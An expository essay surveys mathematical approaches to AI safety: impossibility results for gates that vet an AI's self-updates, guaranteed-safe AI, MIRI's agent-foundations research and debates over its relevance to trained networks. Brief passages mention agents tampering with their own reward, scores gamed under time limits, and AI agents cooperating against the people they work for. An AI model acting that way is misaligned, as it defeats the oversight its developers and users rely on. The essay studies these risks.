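Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study a gate that automatically accepts or rejects each update an AI proposes to itself. In their main example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Ideally, the gate would always reach a decision, accept only updates that raise the score, and never reject one that does. They prove that no gate can do all of this:

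1. Let the current program p output 0, so its score is 0.
2. Let the proposed update q run the gate on p and q. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0, and if the gate rejects, q outputs 1. A standard construction, similar to the diagonal lemma, gives q access to its own code.
3. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has accepted an update that is not an improvement.
4. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

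The proof assumes that programs can run for any length of time and that an update can depend on the gate's decision. It also works for other scores that depend only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. The result also holds for gates that make random choices, if they must be right at least two-thirds of the time in every case. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

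Only the combination of requirements is impossible. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update. A more useful gate accepts an update only with a proof that it is an improvement, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. If the proof system is sound, this gate never accepts a bad update either, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many good ones. Missing them limits progress without reducing safety.

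A time limit removes the contradiction. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps. The gate can then run each candidate for that many steps and check whether it outputs 1. The program q no longer produces a contradiction because it would have to run the gate, which takes longer than the limit.

But the gate then measures only what happens within the limit. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks but takes longer than the limit on each. Each update makes it fast enough to finish one task within the limit but unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, and the gate correctly measured each increase, but the agent can now solve only 5 tasks instead of 10. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

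### A world model, a specification and a proof

If the general question is undecidable, developers can design a system together with its proof. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a plan for doing this with AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, to standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. The approach has three components:

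- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the dam, the specification could be that the water never reaches the top. The world model could be that the river brings in at most 200 cubic metres of water a second, and that gates at least 30% open release at least 220 whenever the water is within a metre of the top. The water can then never rise through the last metre, so if it starts below that, it never reaches the top. Together with the earlier proof that the gates stay at least 30% open, this proves that the controller meets the specification for every T.

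Nobody has to trust whoever wrote T or the proof. Undecidability is no obstacle, because the verifier doesn't have to give a verdict on every possible controller. If nobody can find a proof for one design, the developer can try another.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on this approach, with Dalrymple as director. The programme's original plan was to create tools for writing world models and specifications, use AI to help produce the models and proofs, and test the approach in practical applications.

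Critics object that getting the world model and the specification right is harder than the proof. If a storm brings in 300 cubic metres a second, or a fallen tree blocks a gate, the dam may overflow despite a valid proof. The specification can also leave out something important. Keeping the gates fully open forever would satisfy it but might flood a village downstream. Melo and colleagues have the same problem with their judge function, and say that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. For a chatbot, the world model would have to cover how people react to what they read, which no known formula describes.

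One reply is that a world model can set limits without making exact predictions. Engineers can state a river's maximum flow without forecasting its exact flow, and hydrologists can challenge the figure because it is written down. Proofs are also easier to apply when the relevant part of the world is a machine. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. They assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, worked correctly, which is much safer than assuming that any current model of human behaviour is correct.

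The objection is therefore much stronger for general-purpose assistants than for systems with narrow tasks. This also gives some support to the claim by Alfonseca's group that restricted systems could not help with society's hardest problems. But the difficulty is in describing those problems mathematically, and computability theory doesn't show that it can't be overcome.

### Proofs written by AI

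The labour involved used to be a strong argument against formal proofs. The seL4 project took about 20 person-years, including the development of its tools, and produced about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. In 2026, AI models took about two months to write most of Duclaux and colleagues' Lean proofs about open-source games, which are of similar length. The projects are not directly comparable, since one concerned working software and the other idealised programs. Still, the difference suggests that writing formal proofs now takes much less labour for at least some projects.

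But people still have to check the definitions that an AI-written proof relies on. For the dam, these definitions would describe the river, the gates and what counts as harm. An AI could draft them too, but checking them against the real river would take measurements that no proof can replace.

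## Why logicians and mathematicians were recruited

In 2013 MIRI went looking for people who could turn worries about AI into mathematical definitions and prove things about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the institute in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the development of AI. But he came to think that an AI far more capable than people could be dangerous, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger instead. Its staff called their goal "Friendly AI".

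### The 2013 course list

A member of MIRI's staff compiled *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013) with several interns. Its main author had first assumed that Friendly AI was a programming problem, but had come to think it was mostly a mathematical one, because nobody had yet formalised most of the theory of self-reference and decision-making.

The list has 22 subjects, with suggested courses at four universities. Five of them belong to mathematical logic: set theory, introductory logic, incompleteness, metamathematics and model theory. The list included logic because an AI that rewrites itself has to reason about its own code. It included incompleteness because Gödel's theorem seemed to be an obstacle to repeated self-improvement. The list's compilers expected someone to find a way past it eventually, and thought metamathematics was the obvious place to start looking,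 but "definitely not the whole answer".

Changing the axioms does not remove the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, so researchers studying successor agents later looked for weaker kinds of trust.

The other recommendations show what sort of AI the compilers had in mind. They favoured functional programming, a style that makes it easier for a machine to check that code is correct, and hoped that programmers would write the first self-modifying AIs this way. They also recommended a course on automated program verification. One of the 22 entries covered machine learning, and deep learning appeared only in a closing line of further topics. One reader complained that the list had no course on game theory, which an AI that deals with other agents would need.

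Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, explained the hiring policy in the discussion below the list. He wrote that most of the open problems were still philosophy, and that someone had to turn them into mathematics and then solve them. Programming would matter later, so for the time being MIRI wanted great mathematicians more than great programmers. His models were John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had turned the idea of rational preference into a few axioms, and Claude Shannon, who had done something similar for information.

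Muehlhauser had also said that the work might need "fundamental" new mathematics. He withdrew the word "fundamental" after a reader objected that existing mathematics can express most problems and that nobody understood this one well enough to know what it would take. A more modest argument for hiring mathematicians in the same exchange was that only a mathematical theory would be accurate enough, and that people without mathematical training probably couldn't develop one.

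That case is reasonable, but it supports hiring statisticians or geometers just as well as logicians. The focus on logic came from how MIRI chose its problems.

### What a bigger computer would not fix

In the essay *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI explained that it looked for problems that people would be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". For example, one could suppose that the AI has an enormous computer and a very simple goal. MIRI then kept the problems that passed three tests:

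- Researchers could do productive mathematics on them now.
- Ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve them.
- People could not safely leave them to a machine, because an unreliable reasoner is a poor choice to design a reliable one.

The essay's example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. We know how such a computer could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end. We also know how it could get a high score from a sealed box that gives out questions and scores the answers. It would treat every program up to some length as a possible explanation of how the box works, discard those that don't match the box's behaviour so far, and choose answers that the remaining programs predict will score well.

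Neither method would make diamonds, because each theory of the world would be a program that outputs observations, and the computer would have no way to identify which part of that program represents carbon atoms. A faster computer would have the same problem.

MIRI defended this way of working by comparing it to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it had unlimited time. Practical programs took decades longer and did not work by exhaustive search, but someone who knew only what Poe knew would not have been ready to start writing one. MIRI wanted to do the same for AI alignment by describing a solution in principle, even if it would need unlimited time to run.

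The Löbian obstacle would remain even with unlimited computing power, because Löb's theorem applies to an agent that can search every proof. A faster computer would let the parent program find proofs sooner, but it would not make any new theorems provable, so the parent still could not approve its child program in general.

Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, gives a small example about choice. A universe program turns the agent's output into an outcome by one table, but the agent relies on a different table, which is wrong:

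| Agent's output | What the agent expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One | Low | Low |
| Two | High | Medium |
| Three | Medium | High |

The agent wants High, but it outputs Two and gets Medium. The table shows that Three would have been better. The agent provably outputs Two, so any claim about what would happen if it output Three is a logical counterfactual. More computing power does not help, because researchers lack a theory of how to evaluate such claims.

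Logical uncertainty fits this rule less well. A reasoner with unlimited time could compute any digit of π, so most of the problem exists only because computing power is limited. Soares included it because nobody could yet say, even in theory, what a reasoner with limited computing power should believe. Logical induction later provided an answer in the form of an algorithm that, like Shannon's for chess, is far too slow to use.

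Logicians had spent most of a century studying ideal reasoners that never run out of time. Anyone who assumes unlimited computing power and wants problems on which mathematicians can make immediate progress will therefore find many in logic. The rule also selected problems outside logic, as the diamond example shows.

### How people joined, and who they were

MIRI said in the same essay that it chose researchers for their ability in mathematics and computer science, not for forecasting or political skill. Soares said people usually joined the institute either by attending a research workshop and getting to know the staff, or by solving one of the open problems on MIRI's research forum and posting the result. Workshops had few places and there were often long gaps between them, so he called the forum the fastest way to start contributing.

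MIRI also attracted people in less conventional ways. The 2013 course list recommends *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction, on the grounds that it predictably persuades readers that Friendly AI is important. MIRI also offered summer internships, and in summer 2018 it had 6 interns and 30 summer fellows.

Andrew Critch's *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016) addresses "mathematicians, logicians, and computer scientists with a taste for theory-building". Critch had met many such people through his work on logical inductors and on programs that cooperate, and they wanted to know what they could contribute. He offered two problems, defining control in logical terms and finding a workable theory of reasoners with limited resources, and deliberately left out any justification of their relevance to AI alignment.

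MIRI mostly recruited people with general mathematical ability rather than professional logicians, and they learned the logic they needed. Professional logicians such as Gödel, Tarski, Löb and Gaifman proved the theorems this research depends on decades before MIRI existed. Yudkowsky is self-taught, and Nate Soares came from software engineering. Critch has a doctorate in mathematics and Paul Christiano has one in computer science, neither of them in logic. These four are only some of the contributors, but in MIRI's 2018 update, Soares wrote that many of the staff had backgrounds in physics, and that those who came from programming tended to be interested in type theory, formal logic or probability.

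Scott Garrabrant's advice to newcomers supports the same conclusion. Soares's guide quotes him as saying that the introductory course in every branch of mathematics had helped him much more than the later courses. He also recommended learning enough to understand all the fixed-point theorems. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist in logical induction, and Kakutani's does the same for the probabilities in Christiano's theory of self-reference. Both theorems come from topology and analysis rather than logic.

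### From mathematicians to engineers, and then to policy

By 2016 MIRI had a second research agenda, on machine learning. A larger change came in 2018, when it had projects that good engineers from many backgrounds could advance. Until then, Soares wrote, the institute had known how to speed up its research only by adding "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". The new projects involved building software, much of it in the functional language Haskell, to test ideas about alignment, and looking for an alternative to the way developers train neural networks. Applicants did not need a doctorate or research experience.

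MIRI's policy of keeping results private, which it announced at the same time, made recruitment harder, as Soares admitted. With less public research, MIRI would attract fewer people and have fewer chances to try working with them before hiring them. The policy also largely closed the second route in, because outsiders could not solve unpublished problems.

Money was not the main constraint in these years. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended about $2.1 million over two years for MIRI, and in 2020 MIRI announced a further $7.7 million over two years.

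MIRI later added updates to the top of Soares's guide. In March 2019 it advised programmers to apply for a workshop on AI risk or for an engineering job without studying MIRI's research first. In June 2022 it reported that it was hiring less and had stopped running the workshops. It referred readers with questions to Buck Shlegeris, who had handled technical recruiting at MIRI in 2018 and was by then at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Christiano, who co-wrote several of the early results with MIRI researchers, was at OpenAI in 2018 and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

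In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication in 2023. It now wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems much better. Some technical research continued. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public.

This reversed an earlier division of labour. MIRI had left politics to others because it thought its advantage lay in mathematics, and in 2018 Soares still wrote that the institute's aim was research and not persuasion. Its leaders continued to believe that alignment needs better theory, but they came to doubt that the theory would arrive in time. A participant in the 2026 forum discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that MIRI used to present alignment as a maths problem and then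 "mostly gave up" on finishing its technical agenda in time.

### The invitation of 2026

That discussion began when a mathematician reported that colleagues feared losing their jobs to AI systems that prove theorems. Some senior researchers were leaving for AI companies, and the mathematician thought many had never considered whether AI might be catastrophic. The more urgent aim was to reach them before they joined the companies building the most capable systems, and recruiting them to alignment was only a "stretch goal". Conversations with about 20 friends and colleagues had gone well, but they depended on existing trust and would be hard to repeat on a larger scale.

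In the same thread, Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, announced a public collection of open problems called MAIS ("Math for AI Safety"). It grew out of his invitation to mathematicians, *Math for AI safety*, whose stated purpose is recruitment. Levine refers readers to Xiaoyu He's *Existential Risk from AI: An Exposition for Mathematicians* (2026) for the case that AI threatens human survival.

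Levine wants to encourage an attitude he calls "civic". In his terms, an artisanal mathematician works by hand for the sake of beauty and understanding, an industrial one uses AI to produce theorems faster, and a civic one asks which theorems would help society deal with new technology. One person can be all three, and Levine calls his own article civic in purpose and industrial in method. He wrote the first draft with an AI model that had summarised about 100 papers on AI safety.

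The article is organised by field so that mathematicians can turn to their own. Logic comes first, together with game theory, because of the surprising result that two FairBots cooperate. But only one of the eight open problems is in logic and game theory. One is in probability, and the other six, three in algebra and three in geometric analysis, are about neural networks.

One of these concerns a simple game in which a player must collect a coin. If the coin is almost always at the right-hand end during training, "go to the coin" and "go right" both fit nearly all the training examples, differing only when the coin is somewhere else. Levine asks for the probability that a small network learns to go right, given how often the coin moved during training. Solving this problem requires someone who can analyse how training changes a network's weights, and Löb's theorem does not help with that.

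AI models also produced much of the problem collection. One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems. Levine then asked another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether the problems were well defined, still open and relevant to safety. While checking the logic problem, Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis.

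MIRI's third test was whether people could safely hand a problem to a machine. The episode suggests that they can now hand over some of the mathematics, since others can check a gap in a proof once someone has pointed it out. A judgment about whether a problem matters for safety is harder to check, and Levine relied on a model for part of that too.

### Two cases for the same recruits

In 2013 MIRI was preparing for AI that did not exist yet. It expected programmers to write such a system deliberately, and it wanted the theory ready first. Logic mattered because the system would have to reason about its own code. Levine starts from systems that companies already train and sell, even though their engineers often cannot explain how they work. He fears that competition will push people to hand decisions to these systems, and that governments and companies staffed mainly by AI agents will drift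 away from what people value. In his article, logic helps explain how such agents might cooperate, including against the people they work for. He does not use the argument about self-improvement.

Muehlhauser and Levine both see making vague ideas precise as a job for mathematicians. Muehlhauser wanted people who could turn philosophy into mathematics, and Levine wants people who can define and measure properties such as being steerable. To show what goes wrong without this precision, Levine describes a service that recommends videos or articles. Its developers want it to benefit users, but they never define "benefit" and measure time spent on the platform instead, so content that makes people angry or addicted scores well.

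The 2026 case depends less on predictions about how developers will build AI, because researchers can study existing systems. It is also a weaker case for logic in particular, since someone could accept everything Levine writes about the risks without needing to study incompleteness.

Mathematicians also have more ways into the field than in 2013, when the course list advised readers to write to MIRI. Levine's article recommends the Iliad Intensive, a month-long course on the theory of alignment for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. The MATS and SPAR programmes pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project. SPAR lasts three months and can be done remotely and part-time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs a four-month paid fellowship for experimental work. At ARC, mathematicians can research how to estimate, without proof, what a network will do.

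In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (2025) asked for problems to present at ODYSSEY, a conference on alignment theory. ARC had already contributed some on heuristic arguments, and Kumar hoped for more on formal verification. The Alignment Project has over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists for research on alignment and on controlling AI systems. It funds work in computational complexity theory, but also much research outside mathematics.

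Some participants in the 2026 discussion doubted that this would work. One argued that many of the older problems are either too vague or too hard. Research on agents has relied on general proofs about programs since the work on successors, but programs vary so much that mathematicians can prove little about them in general. For logical counterfactuals, someone must first decide what properties they should have, which is a philosophical question. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these problems agreed. Another participant wanted mathematicians to work on stopping the development of superintelligence and on increasing human intelligence, because nobody alive seemed able to solve alignment. Someone asked whether turning alignment problems into attractive puzzles had ever brought in a useful researcher, and nobody named one.

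## The dispute over whether this work helps with trained AI systems

Most of the research on proof, choice and logical uncertainty belongs to a programme called agent foundations, in which researchers look for mathematical definitions of reasoning and goals for agents that are part of their world. But the leading AI systems are now trained neural networks, and nobody writes down the rule such a network uses to pick an output.

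Suppose such a network ran the dam. It would take in the water level and the forecast, do several billion multiplications and output a gate setting. The parent program's argument for trusting its child started from the fact that the child's code closes the gates only if it finds a proof that closing them is safe. The network doesn't work this way, so the argument fails before it reaches Löb's theorem. The proof that two FairBots cooperate also starts from a fact about their code. A language model can write out a proof when asked, but nothing guarantees that it will act on it. Its answers to two versions of a question may also contradict each other, so it has no fixed set of theorems for Löb's theorem to describe. The theorems are still true, but their assumptions do not fit the systems that companies sell.

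Critics said much of this early on. In a 2013 forum debate about the tiling paper, one critic asked why anyone would start with mathematical logic rather than game theory, solid-state physics or neural networks. A defender answered that an AI has to reason, and that we cannot know what we are building unless we understand reasoning. The critic replied that people reason without mathematical logic, and that we can build a window shade without knowing how it blocks light. The window shade is a weak analogy because we can see at once whether a shade works, while the worry about advanced AI is about situations nobody has tested. The point about people is stronger because it shows that an intelligent system does not need a proof system at its core.

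Hibbard, who listed MIRI as one of his two affiliations, contrasted Google's self-driving car with an imagined AI that talks to everyone and learns a model of human society. Engineers had specified how the car should respond to cyclists and pedestrians. Nobody could write or even understand the AI's model of society, so nobody could build in similar safeguards. He discussed how difficult it is to prove ethical properties of AI systems, and proposed estimating and minimising the probability of failure. ARC now works on such estimates for neural networks.

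### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to judge whether MIRI's research was worth funding. MIRI sent it five recent results. Four were about logical uncertainty, including inductive coherence and the then unpublished work on logical induction. The fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on reflection in HOL4. Each of the four written papers was reviewed by two of four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and its relevance to safety.

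The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale) within 20 years.

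The review had weaknesses. Open Philanthropy had asked for papers by newer staff, partly to avoid judging older work that Christiano might have helped to write. MIRI had predicted that without time for much longer discussions, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. One reader later complained that all four advisers came from machine learning or favoured it, and so might share a blind spot. But Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, was the most optimistic of the four.

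Open Philanthropy called its view of the work's relevance tentative and recommended $500,000, instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. It later renewed the grant, sooner than it had expected, at $3.75 million over three years. One of the main reasons was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. The review made Open Philanthropy more confident that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable, but on balance its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical.

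### Dewey's estimate and the reply

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that an advanced AI would be very worrying if nobody could describe what it was doing. He gave MIRI's programme a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems in time, assuming the programme reached maturity and researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to 10% after allowing for other alignment research.

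His main reason was that he could find no case where a complete set of axioms for an ideal reasoner had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Solomonoff's prediction method and Hutter's AIXI were the closest examples. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. He also thought a practical approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

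Dewey favored training systems to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. Developers of language models have since taken an approach closer to his than to MIRI's, though this doesn't show that his approach is safe. He still wanted someone to fund MIRI's work at about its existing scale, because few others would and because it might turn out to matter more than he thought.

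Soares replied that he did not expect anyone to prove an advanced AI safe or to write one without bugs. He worried about early design decisions that look small but cause trouble for decades. His example was the C programming language, which marks the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the start. A program that misjudges where the text ends can overwrite other parts of memory, and such errors are still a major source of security flaws.

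The example shows why someone might want a theory before building anything. But the designers of C chose how to store text, while the developers of a neural network choose its data, its architecture and how to score its outputs. Nobody has shown what Löb's theorem or logical induction implies about those choices.

### Four arguments for the research

Critics and defenders often had different arguments in mind. Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguished four of these arguments in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*.

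The most modest claim is that the research has incidental utility, meaning that it teaches us something useful for safety, whether or not other research would teach us more. Wei Dai argued, for example, that decision theory helps people recognise failures that come from flawed decision procedures. If so, mistakes like the one in the five-and-ten problem should sometimes appear in real agents, and people who know the theory should notice them sooner. If researchers studied many real agents and never found such a mistake, that would count against the argument. Dai stopped working on decision theory, partly because he feared it might speed up AI capabilities more than safety.

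Defenders of deconfusion make a stronger claim, that researchers are too confused about agents, counterfactuals and logical uncertainty to have any hope of aligning advanced AI. They compare this to planning a trip to the Moon without calculus or Newton's physics. The theory they want does not have to be exact. Soares expected a better understanding of counterfactual reasoning to help with deception, unstable goals and several other problems.

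This claim is hard to test because it includes no date or description of how the work will help. The clearest evidence against it would be an advanced AI that developers had aligned reliably without any such understanding. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that work on machine learning also reduces confusion. Rohin Shah, another critic, thought an imprecise theory would be too many steps away from a working system to help.

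A third argument, which Rice and Manheim call precise specification, is that an exact theory would let people build at least one advanced AI from the ground up and understand how it reasons. Demski has written that he expects this to be possible at some point. If the argument is right, we should see designs that become more capable while remaining understandable. The argument fails if no exact theory exists, or if every version fast enough to use loses the theory's guarantees. It also fails in practice if trained systems become very powerful first and nobody replaces them. Logical induction gives the argument mixed support because its criterion is exact but the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

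A reader of Dewey's assessment suggested that such a theory might help even if it described only part of a system. When several programs share data, they can corrupt it or wait for each other forever. Engineers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, to state requirements such as "a program that asks for the file eventually gets it". They then know what to check, although they still have to write the programs themselves.

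The most ambitious argument, prediction, requires a theory that can roughly predict what any agent will do, including a trained network that nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who made this argument, though critics seemed to attribute it to people there. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, did make it, and compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which predicts the behaviour of a gas without following each molecule. The prediction argument is the easiest of the four to test, because we should be able to use such a theory to learn something about an existing network that we could not otherwise have worked out.

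The objection about trained networks most weakens the case for prediction, which is a claim about those networks. Supporters of precise specification can accept the objection because they want to build a different kind of system, but they then need enough time to build it.

### Whether rationality has an exact theory

In 2018 Ngo used the term "realism about rationality" for the belief that intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. Any object's momentum is its mass times its velocity. Fitness is as central to biology as momentum is to physics, but no biologist can write a simple equation for a given animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body and surroundings. Ngo doubted that intelligence resembles momentum, partly because human brains and neural networks are both messy.

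Shah gave the example of a Python programmer, who can add two numbers without thinking about how the chip does it, and can build a large program on that operation because it almost never fails. But if each layer is only roughly right, the errors accumulate. Shah expected theories of rationality to be too imprecise to support several layers, and a theory of ideal agents is several layers away from a working AI.

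Demski accepted that rationality may be more like fitness but said this didn't settle the dispute, since biologists still need the theory of evolution. They have built on the concept of fitness, for example to explain why animals help their relatives. Demski added that a good security argument depends on a few assumptions that are each very likely, not on an accurate model of everything. For example, someone protecting a computer doesn't need to predict exactly what each attacker will do.

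Shah replied that to learn how an antidepressant works, we should study animals that take it before studying what makes animals fit. By the end of the exchange, Shah and Demski agreed that a better understanding of rationality was possible but doubted it would arrive in time to affect real systems. Demski worked on it anyway because he was even more pessimistic about doing without it.

Ngo has since written that he changed his position dramatically and now holds a view very close to the one he criticised. The mathematics gives evidence for both sides. A single criterion for logical inductors implies many properties that people had wanted separately, as we would expect if an exact theory existed. But more than a decade of work on logical counterfactuals has produced no definition of comparable strength. Even if an exact theory exists, Dewey's doubts about whether anyone could use it would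 remain.

### Problems that suit mathematicians

MIRI deliberately chose problems on which mathematicians could make progress straight away. The critic in the 2013 debate suspected that people supported the research partly because the problems were interesting and working on them gave people a community. MIRI's side lent this some support when it replied that people who wanted to help had earlier drifted away because MIRI had no technical problems to give them.

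The history shows that MIRI had reasons to choose these problems besides their importance for safety, but it does not show that the problems are unimportant. In a public MIRI Q&A (2016), Jessica Taylor said that its researchers might assume an extremely powerful machine learning system instead of unlimited computing power, so the problems can also be about trained systems.

We can check whether each problem applies to trained systems by replacing the proof-based agent with a trained one. Logical uncertainty still applies, because a language model must often predict whether a program will crash before anyone runs it. The five-and-ten problem does not carry over in the same form, because its spurious proofs mislead only an agent that acts on proofs. The criticism that MIRI chose problems to suit mathematicians therefore applies more strongly to the work on proof-based choice than to the work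 on logical uncertainty.

### Evidence of practical use

No published case appears to show a developer changing how it trains, evaluates or verifies a deployed AI system because of a theorem from this research. The nearest candidates are the proofs about the seL4 operating system, which come from the separate field of software verification, and ARC's estimates, which have not reached deployed systems and beat sampling mainly on networks with random weights.

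Formal methods for AI are a separate and still small field. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) counted about 30 papers a year, up from about 3 in 2018, while papers on large language models had passed 1,000 a year. He noted that major AI companies' safety work did not aim at anything like a proof. In August 2026 ARIA, which published his paper, moved this area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. Success there would show that proofs about AI systems are useful, but not that we need a theory of systems that prove things about themselves.

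Other ideas from MIRI did spread. Researchers led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley took up the problems of giving an AI the right values and making it accept correction. MIRI also pointed to overlap between its interests and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda by machine learning researchers. One shared interest was how to stop an agent from tampering with its own reward. Neither example relies on theorems about provability. Dewey concluded that MIRI's unusual style and its position outside universities could not fully explain why AI researchers ignored its logic, since they had adopted other MIRI ideas. He thought such factors did explain why philosophers had neglected MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a significant advance.

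Theoretical work can also be useful in practice when its guarantees no longer hold. Q-learning is a method for learning which actions bring the most reward. Mathematicians proved that it finds the best actions if it keeps a table with an entry for every action in every situation. DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network to play Atari games, which made the method far more useful even though the proof no longer applied. Logical induction could influence AI systems in a similar way, but there is no sign yet that it has.

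### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, also treats the lack of tests as the main issue and describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Mathematicians can derive theorems from any axioms, while scientists have to explain observations. Altair wants concepts that are true of real agents but finds it difficult to see how experiments would help.

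One critic replied that without experiments nobody can tell whether the mathematics describes anything real, and another compared the field to string theory. Defenders answered that Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. The first critic thought theories like these had succeeded only because later experiments corrected them. Someone working in the field replied that the aim was to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and a critic asked for examples of such predictions.

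The work continues despite the dispute. LessWrong's *Agent foundations* topic page lists a paper on sequence prediction that Vanessa Kosoy posted in April 2026.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak warned in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) against counting on AI to supply the missing theory. He expected no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents, so there would be no period in between to finish the theory. He also thought safety would require several layers of defence rather than one brilliant idea.

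AI models have already made proofs much easier to produce, but it is less clear that they can find the right definition of a logical counterfactual. Some defenders of the research also expect that any AI that speeds up this work will speed up progress in AI capabilities.

When AI systems help build their successors, we again face the question of how to trust a successor whose actions we cannot predict. The Löbian obstacle need not arise, because developers judge a new model by testing it instead of waiting for a proof. But a more capable successor may face situations that the tests did not cover. Research on tiling describes this difficulty clearly but offers developers no method for dealing with it.

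Agents that trade or negotiate with each other are a more direct application. But an agent cannot tell what a trained model will do by reading its billions of weights, so we do not yet know whether the results on partial transparency, which came from short hand-written programs, apply to trained models.

Even people who work on agent foundations disagree about how many others should join them. *My research agenda in agent foundations* says that an additional person would do more good by slowing AI down, but that its author continues with theory because of a greater talent for it. Others think Yudkowsky concluded too quickly that the theory would come too late. They argue that progress might slow or governments might delay the most powerful systems, perhaps by a decade or two, so the theory is worth funding now to have it ready for systems far more capable than people.
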